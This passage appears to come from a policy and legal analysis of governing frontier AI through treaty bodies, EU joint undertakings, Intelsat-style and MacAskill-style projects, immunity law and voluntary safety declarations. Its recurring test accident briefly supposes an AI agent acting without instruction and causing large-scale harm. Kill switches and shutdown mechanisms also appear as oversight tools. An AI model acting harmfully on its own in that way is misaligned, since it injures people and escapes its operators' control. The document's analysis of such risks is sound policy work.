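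An organisation also needs an agreement with each country that hosts it. CERN signed one with Switzerland in 1955 and another with France in 1965, when the site spread across the border. Later agreements among all three cover emergency help and the law that applies to contractors working on both sides. An AI organisation would need similar terms wherever it had a data centre, covering at least the power supply, the guards and the conditions for entry by the host's officials.

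In return, the 2004 protocol requires CERN to cooperate with national authorities on health, safety and the environment, and to provide a fair and binding way to settle claims for damage it causes. The Director-General must waive an employee's immunity if it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation's work. The Council has no such duty to waive CERN's own immunity.

### An EU joint undertaking

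*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is the most detailed plan that borrows CERN's name. It proposes a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, at an estimated cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Unlike CERN, the laboratory would be a joint undertaking, a body that the EU creates by regulation under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The EU is a member of each joint undertaking, alongside states, companies or both.

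They chose a joint undertaking after commissioning a legal comparison of six models. A treaty body like CERN would take too long to negotiate. The European Research Council, which funds basic research, cannot act as a separate legal entity or carry out joint research with companies. A joint undertaking can accept public and private money, sell what it develops, and admit countries outside the EU. They want the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as founding members. A joint undertaking is also quick to set up. EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for Europe, was operating ten months after it was proposed. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) describes a January amendment that allows the EU to invest in "AI gigafactories", which are very large data centres for AI. The EU therefore already uses the form for AI computing, though not for building frontier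 models.

The laboratory's board would consist of political representatives of the member countries, with votes partly weighted by investment and a supermajority required for major decisions. Petropoulos and colleagues chose this design because they think politics would still influence a board that looked neutral, only less openly. The executive director would run the laboratory but would need the board's approval for significant decisions about scaling up or distributing models. The Scaling and Deployment Board, a separate group of independent experts, would advise on those decisions and audit whether the laboratory followed its safety framework.

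One advantage they claim, that a joint undertaking can pay competitive salaries, is doubtful. They write that EuroHPC chose its restrictive hiring conditions voluntarily, but the standard terms for nine other joint undertakings, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/2085* (2021), apply the EU's civil service rules to all their staff. EuroHPC, whose own regulation has similar terms, had only 36 staff by the end of 2023, which it attributed to difficulty recruiting specialists. The AI laboratory would need an exemption, and other EU bodies that struggle to hire would presumably ask for one too.

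The plan's legal chapter does not discuss who would pay for an accident. Under the standard terms, a joint undertaking must compensate for any damage its staff cause in their duties, using its own resources, and must carry appropriate insurance. Its members owe nothing beyond their contributions, so member governments have much the same limited liability as shareholders. Staff have the same immunity as EU officials, so victims cannot sue them personally for official acts unless the EU waives it.

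Victims can, however, sue the joint undertaking at the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. This is a large advantage over the CERN protocol, and Petropoulos and colleagues could have cited it. A hospital could sue as well as a patient, which the product liability directive does not allow. But the court normally requires a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and when officials had wide discretion, this is harder to show than ordinary carelessness. A victim who won would still need the court's permission to seize the undertaking's property.

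Joint undertakings also expire. The nine under the 2021 regulation end in 2031, after which liquidators pay the debts and divide any surplus among the members. If a model caused a disaster after its developer closed, there might be nobody left to sue.

### Intelsat

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Intelsat is a neglected precedent for a joint AI project. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the paper. In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. It chose to share one through Intelsat, largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War.

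Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) in 1962. It was a private company whose shares were divided equally between telecommunications carriers and the public, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat to own the satellites. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return they received a share of the profits, access to the technology, and contracts for their companies if the price and quality were competitive. COMSAT managed the system and hired other firms to build it.

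Votes depended on expected use, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent, and limits on newcomers' votes guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least some European members had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days, so Europe could not block a decision indefinitely. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

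Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had accepted from the start that the members would renegotiate the terms, and it lost influence when they did. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40 percent, and COMSAT handed over management by 1979. Domestic and regional satellites, and later fibre-optic cables, took part of Intelsat's market. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to support the organisation, and the members privatised it in 2001. The company that took over went bankrupt in 2020.

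MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that a powerful country may accept some control by its allies over a commercially and strategically important technology. Intelsat is good evidence that this has happened once. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that AI has higher stakes and more important military uses, and that governments were more involved in developing satellites than they have been in AI. Intelsat's privatisation deserves more weight than proponents usually give it, because a privatised satellite company is harmless, but an AI organisation that lost its members' support might pass very dangerous models to whoever bought it.

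### MacAskill's proposed project

MacAskill applied the precedent to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan and includes a draft treaty in plain English. He is tentative about the plan and expects many of its details to be wrong.

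Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is left out to make China more likely to join later. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent together. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries that follow the project's rules. Later members could buy the remaining 23 percent, including companies, which would receive profits but have no votes.

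The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of the computing would be in the United States. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, to discourage the American government from taking over. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders.

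Votes would follow equity, so the United States could win any decision that needed a simple majority. Major decisions, such as which developer to hire and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. If votes exactly matched equity, the founders would together have 67 percent, barely enough. Any founder with more than a third of a percentage point of the votes could then block a release unless other members made up the difference.

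The draft treaty is less clear than the plan it is meant to carry out. The plan also requires two-thirds of the founding countries, six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, but the draft omits this requirement. That could matter a great deal, because the draft does not settle how non-voting equity affects the vote count. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only the founders' equity counted, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 percent, and could make every major decision alone. It would keep a two-thirds majority until other countries had bought more than 11 percent. The treaty should restore the requirement that six founders agree.

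Requiring a supermajority for release favours caution, because a model stays unreleased if the members cannot agree. In most companies, management can release a model unless somebody stops it. But starting a training run is not among the listed major decisions, so the United States could order one against everyone else's wishes. Enforcing the treaty also requires a two-thirds vote, so the other members could never vote to punish the United States and would have to rely on the kill switches.

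The plan would have members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty would let them train a model with more than 10^27 operations if the project approved and could verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. That threshold is ten times the American states' threshold of 10^26, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach. An efficient company could therefore have stayed at the frontier without the project's approval, though the project could lower the threshold. The treaty would also bind only governments, so it would not stop Google or xAI unless Congress passed a law.

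Countries that obeyed the limit without joining would receive cheap access to some models and a share of the profits, while those that broke it would be shut out of AI-related trade. MacAskill thinks the United States might agree because it would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. Its allies could also threaten to withhold the machines that make those chips. He admits such threats seem unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

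| | CERN-style treaty body | EU joint undertaking | MacAskill's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it begins | Each state ratifies a treaty | The EU adopts a regulation | Nine states sign an interim treaty |
| Votes | One per state | Partly by investment, as Petropoulos and colleagues propose | By equity, with 52 percent for the United States |
| Who would approve a release | The Director-General, within policy the Council sets | The board of national representatives | Two-thirds of the votes |
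| Where victims could claim | A procedure that the organisation provides | The EU's Court of Justice | The draft does not settle this |
| What members owe | A share of any deficit at dissolution | Their contributions only | The draft does not settle this |

### Suing an international organisation

MacAskill's draft has no clause on liability, immunity or claims. If the founders signed it as it stands, each country's general law on international organisations would govern these matters.

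In the United States, a 1945 statute gives international organisations that the president designates the same immunity as foreign governments. The federal appeals court in Washington long took this to mean almost complete immunity. The Supreme Court took up the question in a case about the Tata Mundra coal power plant in Gujarat, India. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, had helped finance the plant on condition that it met environmental standards. Local fishermen and farmers sued the IFC in Washington, where it is based, for negligently paying out the money without making sure the plant complied.

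In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that the International Organizations Immunities Act gives international organisations the same immunity from suit that foreign governments have today. Since 1976, that immunity has not covered many cases about commercial activity. The Court added that the Act sets only default rules, so an organisation's charter can provide for more immunity or less.

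The villagers still lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021). To use the commercial exception, a claimant must base the case on commercial activity in the United States, on an act there connected with commercial activity elsewhere, or on an act abroad that has a direct effect in the United States. The judges decided that the core of the complaint was how the plant operated in India, because the lending decisions in Washington would not have been wrongful if the plant had harmed nobody. After the lower court's earlier decision, EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court* had predicted that there would not be even a trickle of successful cases.

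An AI developer is easier to sue under these rules than a development bank, because selling subscriptions to an agent is plainly commercial and an American hospital would have been injured in the United States. A German hospital suing in Washington would be closer to the villagers' position, since its injury happened abroad. Its case would still be better than theirs in version B of the test accident, because no independent company stood between the developer and the harm. In version A, the customer who misused the agent would stand between them, as the power plant did in the villagers' case.

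A company that builds AI for an international organisation might claim immunity too. In 1991 a US federal appeals court held that COMSAT was immune from a competitor's antitrust claims over its actions as the American representative in Intelsat, but not over its business as a common carrier. If an international organisation hired OpenAI or Anthropic, its treaty should state that the company can still be sued for its own negligence.

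### When the organisation runs out of money

Overcoming an international organisation's immunity does not help creditors if the organisation cannot pay, as the creditors of the International Tin Council found. The London-based council's members were more than twenty states and the European Economic Community. It kept the price of tin stable by buying metal when the price fell, much of it on credit. In October 1985 it announced that it had run out of money, owing banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds.

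Some creditors had arbitration awards against the council, but by then it had no assets left to seize. English judges refused to wind it up as they would an insolvent company. The creditors then sued the member states, and in 1989 the House of Lords ruled against them. It held that the council was a legal person separate from its members, that English courts could not enforce the treaty behind it, and that no rule of international law made the members pay its debts. The following year the states settled for £182.5 million, a fraction of what the creditors had claimed.

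The Tin Council's creditors were professional traders who could have asked the member governments for guarantees before lending, an opportunity that a hospital shut down by an AI agent would not have. CERN's convention is somewhat better on this point, because its members must cover any deficit if they dissolve the organisation. But they owe that duty to one another, and the Tin Council ruling suggests that an outside creditor could not enforce it in an English court.

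### What a treaty could add

Negotiators can close most of these gaps in advance. They would need to waive immunity from both lawsuits and seizure of assets, because a victim who has only the first waiver can win a judgment and collect nothing. The waivers must also be explicit. The IFC's charter appears to allow lawsuits, yet the appeals court in Washington had held that it did not waive immunity from the villagers' claims.

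A general duty to settle claims is a weak substitute for a waiver of immunity. The United Nations has a duty to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private disputes, the same phrase as in CERN's protocol. After its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York held that this refusal did not remove its immunity. European courts have been a little more willing to ask whether claimants have a reasonable alternative to a national court, but they sometimes uphold immunity even when there is none.

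A claims tribunal would need judges whom the organisation could not dismiss, deadlines, and money that members had paid in beforehand. The international funds that compensate victims of oil tanker spills are a useful precedent. Companies that receive oil by sea pay for these funds, and victims can sue the funds in member countries' courts. The treaty should also specify how to divide the organisation's assets if they cannot cover every claim. No bankruptcy court has authority over an international organisation, so without this rule the first claimants could take everything.

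The 1972 convention on damage from objects launched into space makes states liable when an international organisation fails to pay. If an organisation that has accepted the convention owes compensation and does not pay within six months, its member states that are also parties to the convention become jointly liable for the money. A similar rule would have helped the Tin Council's creditors. The rule covered Intelsat's satellite business, but no proposal for an AI organisation has copied it.

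### The test accident

Suppose an international organisation had released the agent and had the same $40 billion in assets and $2 billion of insurance as the company in earlier sections.

| Arrangement | American victims ($120 billion) | Foreign victims ($80 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| CERN's protocol, no waiver | Whatever the organisation's own procedure awards | The same |
| MacAskill's draft, with no clause on immunity | 21 to 35 cents on the dollar if they prove their claims | Uncertain; up to 21 cents |
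| EU joint undertaking | Up to 21 cents, through the Court of Justice | The same |
| Waiver of both immunities | Up to 21 cents | Up to 21 cents |
| Waiver, and members guarantee the debts | Up to the full award | Up to the full award |

The amount Americans would receive under MacAskill's draft depends on whether foreign victims can claim too. If courts dismissed every foreign claim, Americans alone would share the $42 billion. Under CERN's protocol, the Council could still choose to compensate victims, and governments that expected to work together again might well pay something. But the victims could not force them to, and each government would have to justify the payments abroad to its own taxpayers.

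A guarantee would be expensive. If MacAskill's nine founders covered the missing $158 billion in proportion to their equity, the United States would pay about $123 billion, or some $360 per American, and the other eight together would pay about $35 billion. The founders might accept only a capped guarantee. Unlike limited liability, even that would give the governments that vote on a release a financial reason to refuse a reckless one.

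More people could have prevented the release under these designs than in a company. MacAskill's rule is the strongest check, because a few reluctant allies could have blocked the agent's release. At a joint undertaking, the board's independent advisers would at least have seen the test results. A CERN-style Council would depend on what the Director-General told it, since delegates who meet a few times a year cannot keep up with a fast-moving laboratory. In version A, the staff watching the system would matter more than any vote, as they do in a company.

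### Objections and replies

Critics say that a treaty would come too late. CERN's convention took effect almost three years after the founding states held their first conference in December 1951. Intelsat's interim agreements took two years, and the permanent ones took about four more. Proponents answer that a small group of founders can start with a temporary deal. MacAskill's draft leaves the permanent terms until five years after AGI is developed or 2045, whichever comes first. This would save time but postpone the hardest bargaining until after the project had produced its most powerful system, when the country holding most of the project would have little reason to concede anything. The joint undertaking is a better answer, although it would leave out the United States.

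Sharing secrets among many governments makes them easier to steal, which MacAskill lists as a drawback of an international project compared with a purely American one. CERN would be a poor model for keeping secrets. Its convention forbids military work and requires it to make its results public, and in 2017 about 13,000 visiting and associated scientists used the laboratory alongside about 3,200 employees. Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and technical data. The new proposals are less open. Petropoulos and colleagues would let only full members see the most sensitive models, and MacAskill would start with countries that already share secrets with each other. Splitting the encrypted weights would protect stored copies, but the project would have to decrypt a model in some form to run it, and the contracted developer's staff would work on the model every day.

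The effect on competition depends on who joins. A European laboratory that started behind the American companies could add another competitor to the race. Its budget of up to €35 billion over three years is not much more than Anthropic's revenue in nine months. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that newcomers can compete with less money, and that a careful laboratory could push others towards higher standards. But a laboratory that caught up would put pressure on its rivals, which strengthens the concern about racing. MacAskill wants to end the race by creating a monopoly, at least for a time. Its larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in exchange for a lead long enough to allow pauses. That exchange is worthwhile only if the United States takes part, China stays within the limits, and the members use the lead to slow down.

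An international organisation also has no regulator by default. Inspectors cannot enter its buildings without permission, and its immunity would be an obstacle to any fine. It can still agree to outside oversight, as CERN has done with France and Switzerland on radiation protection and the safety of its installations. The founders of an AI organisation could invite safety inspectors in the same way, preferably from a body that the organisation's own board did not appoint. Petropoulos and colleagues rely on expert boards that report to the member countries and would publish parts of their audits. A joint undertaking that put a model on the EU market would also come under the AI Act. But the European Commission, which enforces the Act against model providers, might also hold the tie-breaking vote on the undertaking's board.

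## Companies as participants in international law

A treaty organisation gets its international rights and immunity from the states that create it. A private developer might acquire some of the same rights, or take on duties directly under international law, without changing its legal form. Governments have occasionally allowed this for other private bodies, and AI developers now sign declarations alongside heads of state. So far, however, international law has given companies many more rights than duties.

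### The 1949 test for international personality

In September 1948, members of Lehi, a Zionist armed group, killed Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator in Palestine. The UN asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, whether an organisation could claim compensation from a government as a state can. In its 1949 opinion, *Reparation for Injuries*, the Court described an international person as one "capable of possessing international rights and duties" and able to bring international claims to protect those rights.

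That definition covers what an international person can do, but not how an entity becomes one. The Court examined how states had treated the UN. Members had given it tasks, permanent organs, the power to make agreements with them, and privileges and immunities on their territory. Because the UN could not have done its work without international personality, the Court concluded that it was an international person, even in relation to non-member states. Israel, which was not yet a member when the Court gave its opinion, later paid the UN about $54,600.

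An ordinary company fails this test because no group of states founded it or gave it public tasks. It exists under one country's law, and that country brings international claims on its behalf. In the *Barcelona Traction* case (1970), the ICJ held that Canada could claim for a power company incorporated there and operating in Spain, but that Belgium, home to most of the shareholders, could not. By that rule, only the United States could bring such a claim for OpenAI or Anthropic. A contract with a government does not change this. In 1952, the Court rejected Britain's argument that an Iranian oil concession to a British company was also a treaty between the two countries.

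The 1949 opinion left room for new kinds of international person. The Court wrote that subjects of law need not all have the same rights, and that their nature depends on the needs of the community. States could therefore give a company a single international right or duty without treating it like a state.

### The Red Cross and ICANN

The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private association under the Swiss Civil Code, a legal form that a Swiss sports club might use. Between 15 and 25 Swiss citizens govern it and choose their own successors. Yet the Geneva Conventions, which every UN member has ratified, authorise it to visit prisoners of war. In 1993 Switzerland recognised its international legal personality and granted it immunity from Swiss courts. The United States has given it the immunities of an international organisation since 1988. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former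 Yugoslavia refused to let prosecutors call a former Red Cross interpreter as a witness, because the organisation relies on confidentiality to get into prisons.

States have recognised the Red Cross internationally without changing its national legal form. They did so because warring governments needed a neutral go-between that none of them controlled. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, sells products for profit, and its home government wants to control it. An independent nonprofit that inspected developers in several countries would be a better candidate because, like the Red Cross, it would have to keep secrets and resist pressure from its home government.

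ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names worldwide, is a California nonprofit founded in 1998 and has no international status. The US Commerce Department supervised its central functions under a contract until October 2016. Governments advise it through a committee, and its board can reject their consensus advice by a 60 percent vote. ICANN's founding articles require it to act in conformity with relevant principles of international law, and arbitrators have applied that clause to complaints against it. An AI developer could adopt a similar clause without government permission, though its shareholders could later remove it.

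California still has power over ICANN. In April 2020 the state's attorney general, who supervises charities, urged ICANN to block the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm, and ICANN did so two weeks later. The attorney general answered only to Californian voters but probably had more influence than anyone else on a decision that affected more than ten million domain names around the world.

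### Contracts, investment treaties and seabed mining

Between 1955 and 1968, Libya granted oil concessions to two American companies, Texaco and California Asiatic, and promised not to alter their rights without their consent. Muammar Gaddafi's government nationalised the concessions in 1973 and 1974. The companies began arbitration, in which Libya refused to take part. In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), the arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, held that international law governed the contracts, partly because they referred to its principles and provided for international arbitration. In his view, the companies had only a limited international capacity, enough to enforce their rights under the contracts, and were not equivalent to states.

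Dupuy ordered Libya to give the concessions back. Libya instead settled by providing $152 million worth of crude oil. Arbitrators in two other cases about the same wave of nationalisations awarded only damages, so Dupuy's award remains contested.

Investors now rely more on treaties. In a typical investment treaty, two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and let those investors take claims straight to arbitration. A company can bring a claim without a contract with the host government or help from its own government. A 1958 convention obliges most of the world's countries to enforce arbitration awards, so these awards are easier to collect abroad than court judgments.

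These rights could discourage governments from restricting AI. Suppose a developer builds a data centre in a country that later orders it to shut down a model. If a treaty covers the investment, the developer could demand compensation. It might lose, as Philip Morris did in 2016 when it challenged Uruguay's cigarette warnings and the arbitrators accepted the state's power to protect public health. But Germany paid four power companies €2.4 billion in 2021 to settle disputes over its closure of nuclear plants, including an arbitration brought by the Swedish utility Vattenfall. Treaty coverage is uneven. For example, the United States has investment treaties with Poland and Romania but not with France or Germany.

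Investment treaties impose few duties on investors in return for the rights they grant. In *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016), the arbitrators accepted that a state could bring a human rights counterclaim against an investor but rejected Argentina's.

The rules for mining the international seabed come closer to balancing companies' rights and duties. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The Authority can fine the company or end the contract, and each can bring the other before a tribunal in Hamburg. A treaty could similarly require developers to hold a contract to train the largest AI models. The United States never joined the seabed scheme, which weakens it. In April 2025 the American subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied for an American permit to mine the international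 seabed.

### What developers have signed beside governments

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

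These promises had a deadline and a stopping rule, but each company set its own limits. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. That decision is hard to reconcile with the stopping rule, but no government could sue over it. A year earlier, the journalist Parmy Olson had argued in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* that governments should require companies to keep the voluntary commitments. California has since made the safety frameworks mandatory, but not the rule against releasing a model whose risks are too high.

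On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and lacks the force of federal law (Outlook India, *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'*).

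The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the signatories set no common risk limits. The signatories also set no deadlines.

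Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This is useful because the American state laws say little about stopping a model before its release. The developers also promised to disclose known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much discretion. Governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The stated aims include legal certainty for companies, so a government could keep this promise by capping liability.

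The signatories published different versions of the declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch text and the one in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include "verification" among the urgent goals, but the Canadian text does not. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is still open to endorsements and updates continue. With a treaty, one government or organisation ordinarily keeps the authentic text and records who has joined.

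None of these documents is a treaty, which is a binding agreement between states or international organisations. A state can bind itself by a public promise, as the ICJ held in 1974 about France's statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but international law has no equivalent rule for companies. National law gives companies' promises some indirect force. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company whose public claims deceive consumers, and an accident victim can cite a broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

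In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he did not object to anything in the declaration, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". That seems right for a company that finds a promise expensive to keep. The declaration may still help governments agree on what a later law should require.

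### Whether developers rival states

Ian Bremmer, who runs a political risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2023 that big technology firms had "effectively become independent, sovereign actors" in the digital realms they created. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) quotes this as the strong form of the claim. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted governments to give these firms a place in negotiations over AI. Suleyman was running an AI company at the time, so he had an interest in the proposal.

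There is evidence for their view. In 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend the Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, the kind of decision that allied governments usually make. Developers can also disagree with their own government in public. In December 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, acknowledged that the US administration took a different position on international AI safety measures, but said OpenAI and Anthropic supported them (ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026)).

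Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, agrees that a few firms now rival states in influence, but is mainly concerned with who gains, who loses and who decides. He warns that a "digital oligarchy" may replace the international institutions of the twentieth century. His argument weighs against Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal, because companies that already have too much power should presumably not receive formal status as well.

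The law professor Kristina Daugirdas thinks both views overstate the change. She argues in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that private actors take part in international affairs only when states let them in, and that states can reverse that decision. The share of international organisations that gave private actors some access rose from 56 percent in 1990 to more than 90 percent two decades later, but the influence of those actors is harder to measure. When accounting standards written by a private body became law in many countries, governments created a board to monitor that body. China's 2021 crackdown on its technology companies erased about a trillion dollars of their market value.

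Events in 2026 largely support Daugirdas's argument as it applies to a developer's own government, since Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's June export-control order without waiting for a court. Her argument is weaker for small countries. Norway or Sierra Leone can exclude an American developer from its market, but it would lose the service and has little else to threaten the developer with.

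Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that companies and states can each gain power without the other losing it. Companies can weaken states by threatening to relocate or by concealing how their models work, and strengthen them by supplying surveillance tools, military systems and economic growth. States can weaken companies through fines, export controls or limits on electricity and chips, and strengthen them with subsidies and lenient rules. Canada's recent conduct fits this account. Global News reported that the government announced a $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian developer Cohere before its latest budget. Cohere signed the Paris Call alongside the government, its new investor.

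The four categories describe relationships well but do not predict which will dominate, and Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they studied only major powers. Still, their account shows a gap in the gatekeeper argument, because a government that depends on a developer for its economy or its army may never use its legal power to exclude that developer.

### Direct duties and their price

Direct duties are attractive because they might bind a company whose home state refuses to regulate it. For example, a treaty could forbid companies to release a model without independent tests, and let the courts of every member state hear claims of violations. Supporters could point to the International Criminal Court, which can try citizens of countries outside its treaty for crimes committed on members' territory. But that court can try only human beings, and its founders considered including companies in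 1998 and decided against it. States have been negotiating a UN treaty on business and human rights since 2014, but its drafts mostly require states to regulate companies instead of binding companies directly.

National courts are divided over whether companies can be sued for violating international law. For about three decades, foreigners used the Alien Tort Statute, an American law of 1789, to sue over violations of international law. Daugirdas notes that a 2013 Supreme Court decision effectively ended such suits over human rights abuses abroad, and in 2018 the Court barred suits under the statute against foreign companies. By contrast, Canada's Supreme Court in 2020 let Eritrean workers proceed with a claim that a Canadian mining company had violated international law by using forced labour.

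A treaty of this kind would probably achieve less than its supporters hope. It would set a common standard and stop a developer from playing member states off against each other, but it would not make the developer's assets in its home country easier to seize.

Companies would also want something in exchange, perhaps immunity like the Red Cross's, standing to challenge governments that ban their models, or votes on the rules. A treaty could impose duties on developers without granting any of these, because the ICJ accepted in 1949 that international persons can have different rights. It could also expressly deny developers immunity, and many governments would insist on that. Daugirdas describes how developing countries led the World Health Organization to adopt rules on its dealings with private bodies after the Gates Foundation had become its second-largest contributor. The greater danger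 is in small agreements between one company and one government, where nobody else is present to object.

Developers who want binding duties do not need a new legal status. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing brands signed a contract with trade unions in which they agreed to pay for factory safety and accept arbitration. Two unions brought cases against brands they accused of delay, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic could turn the Paris promises into a similar contract with the participating governments, with dates, an arbitrator and agreed payments for a breach. Unlike a declaration, the contract would make it expensive for a signatory to back out.

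### The test accident

If the developer had signed the Paris Call before releasing the agent, it would have promised to build a way to shut the agent down. Such a mechanism could shorten the accident in version B, where the model acts without instruction, but nobody could have forced the developer to build or use it.

| Arrangement | Who could enforce a safety duty | Victims' recovery |
|---|---|---|
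| Paris Call as signed | Nobody directly | Up to 21 cents on the dollar, through ordinary claims |
| Contract with governments, with arbitration | The governments that signed | Up to 21 cents |
| Treaty with direct duties and no immunity | Courts in the member states | Up to 21 cents, perhaps with easier proof |
| Recognition with immunity like the Red Cross's | Only whoever the recognition agreement names | Nothing, unless the developer waives immunity or offers compensation |

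If a foreign government closed the developer's local data centre after the accident, the bankrupt company might win compensation under an investment treaty. That country's taxpayers would then be paying the company's creditors, including the victims.

Foreign victims might do better if their own governments took up their claims against the United States. Canada paid about $428,000 in the 1930s for damage that fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia had caused to farms in Washington State. Germany could likewise argue that the United States had failed to take reasonable care to prevent a company on its territory from causing serious harm abroad. It would need American consent to put the claim before a court or arbitrator, because the United States stopped accepting the ICJ's general jurisdiction in 1986. But any money it won would come from the US Treasury, not from the developer's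 $42 billion.
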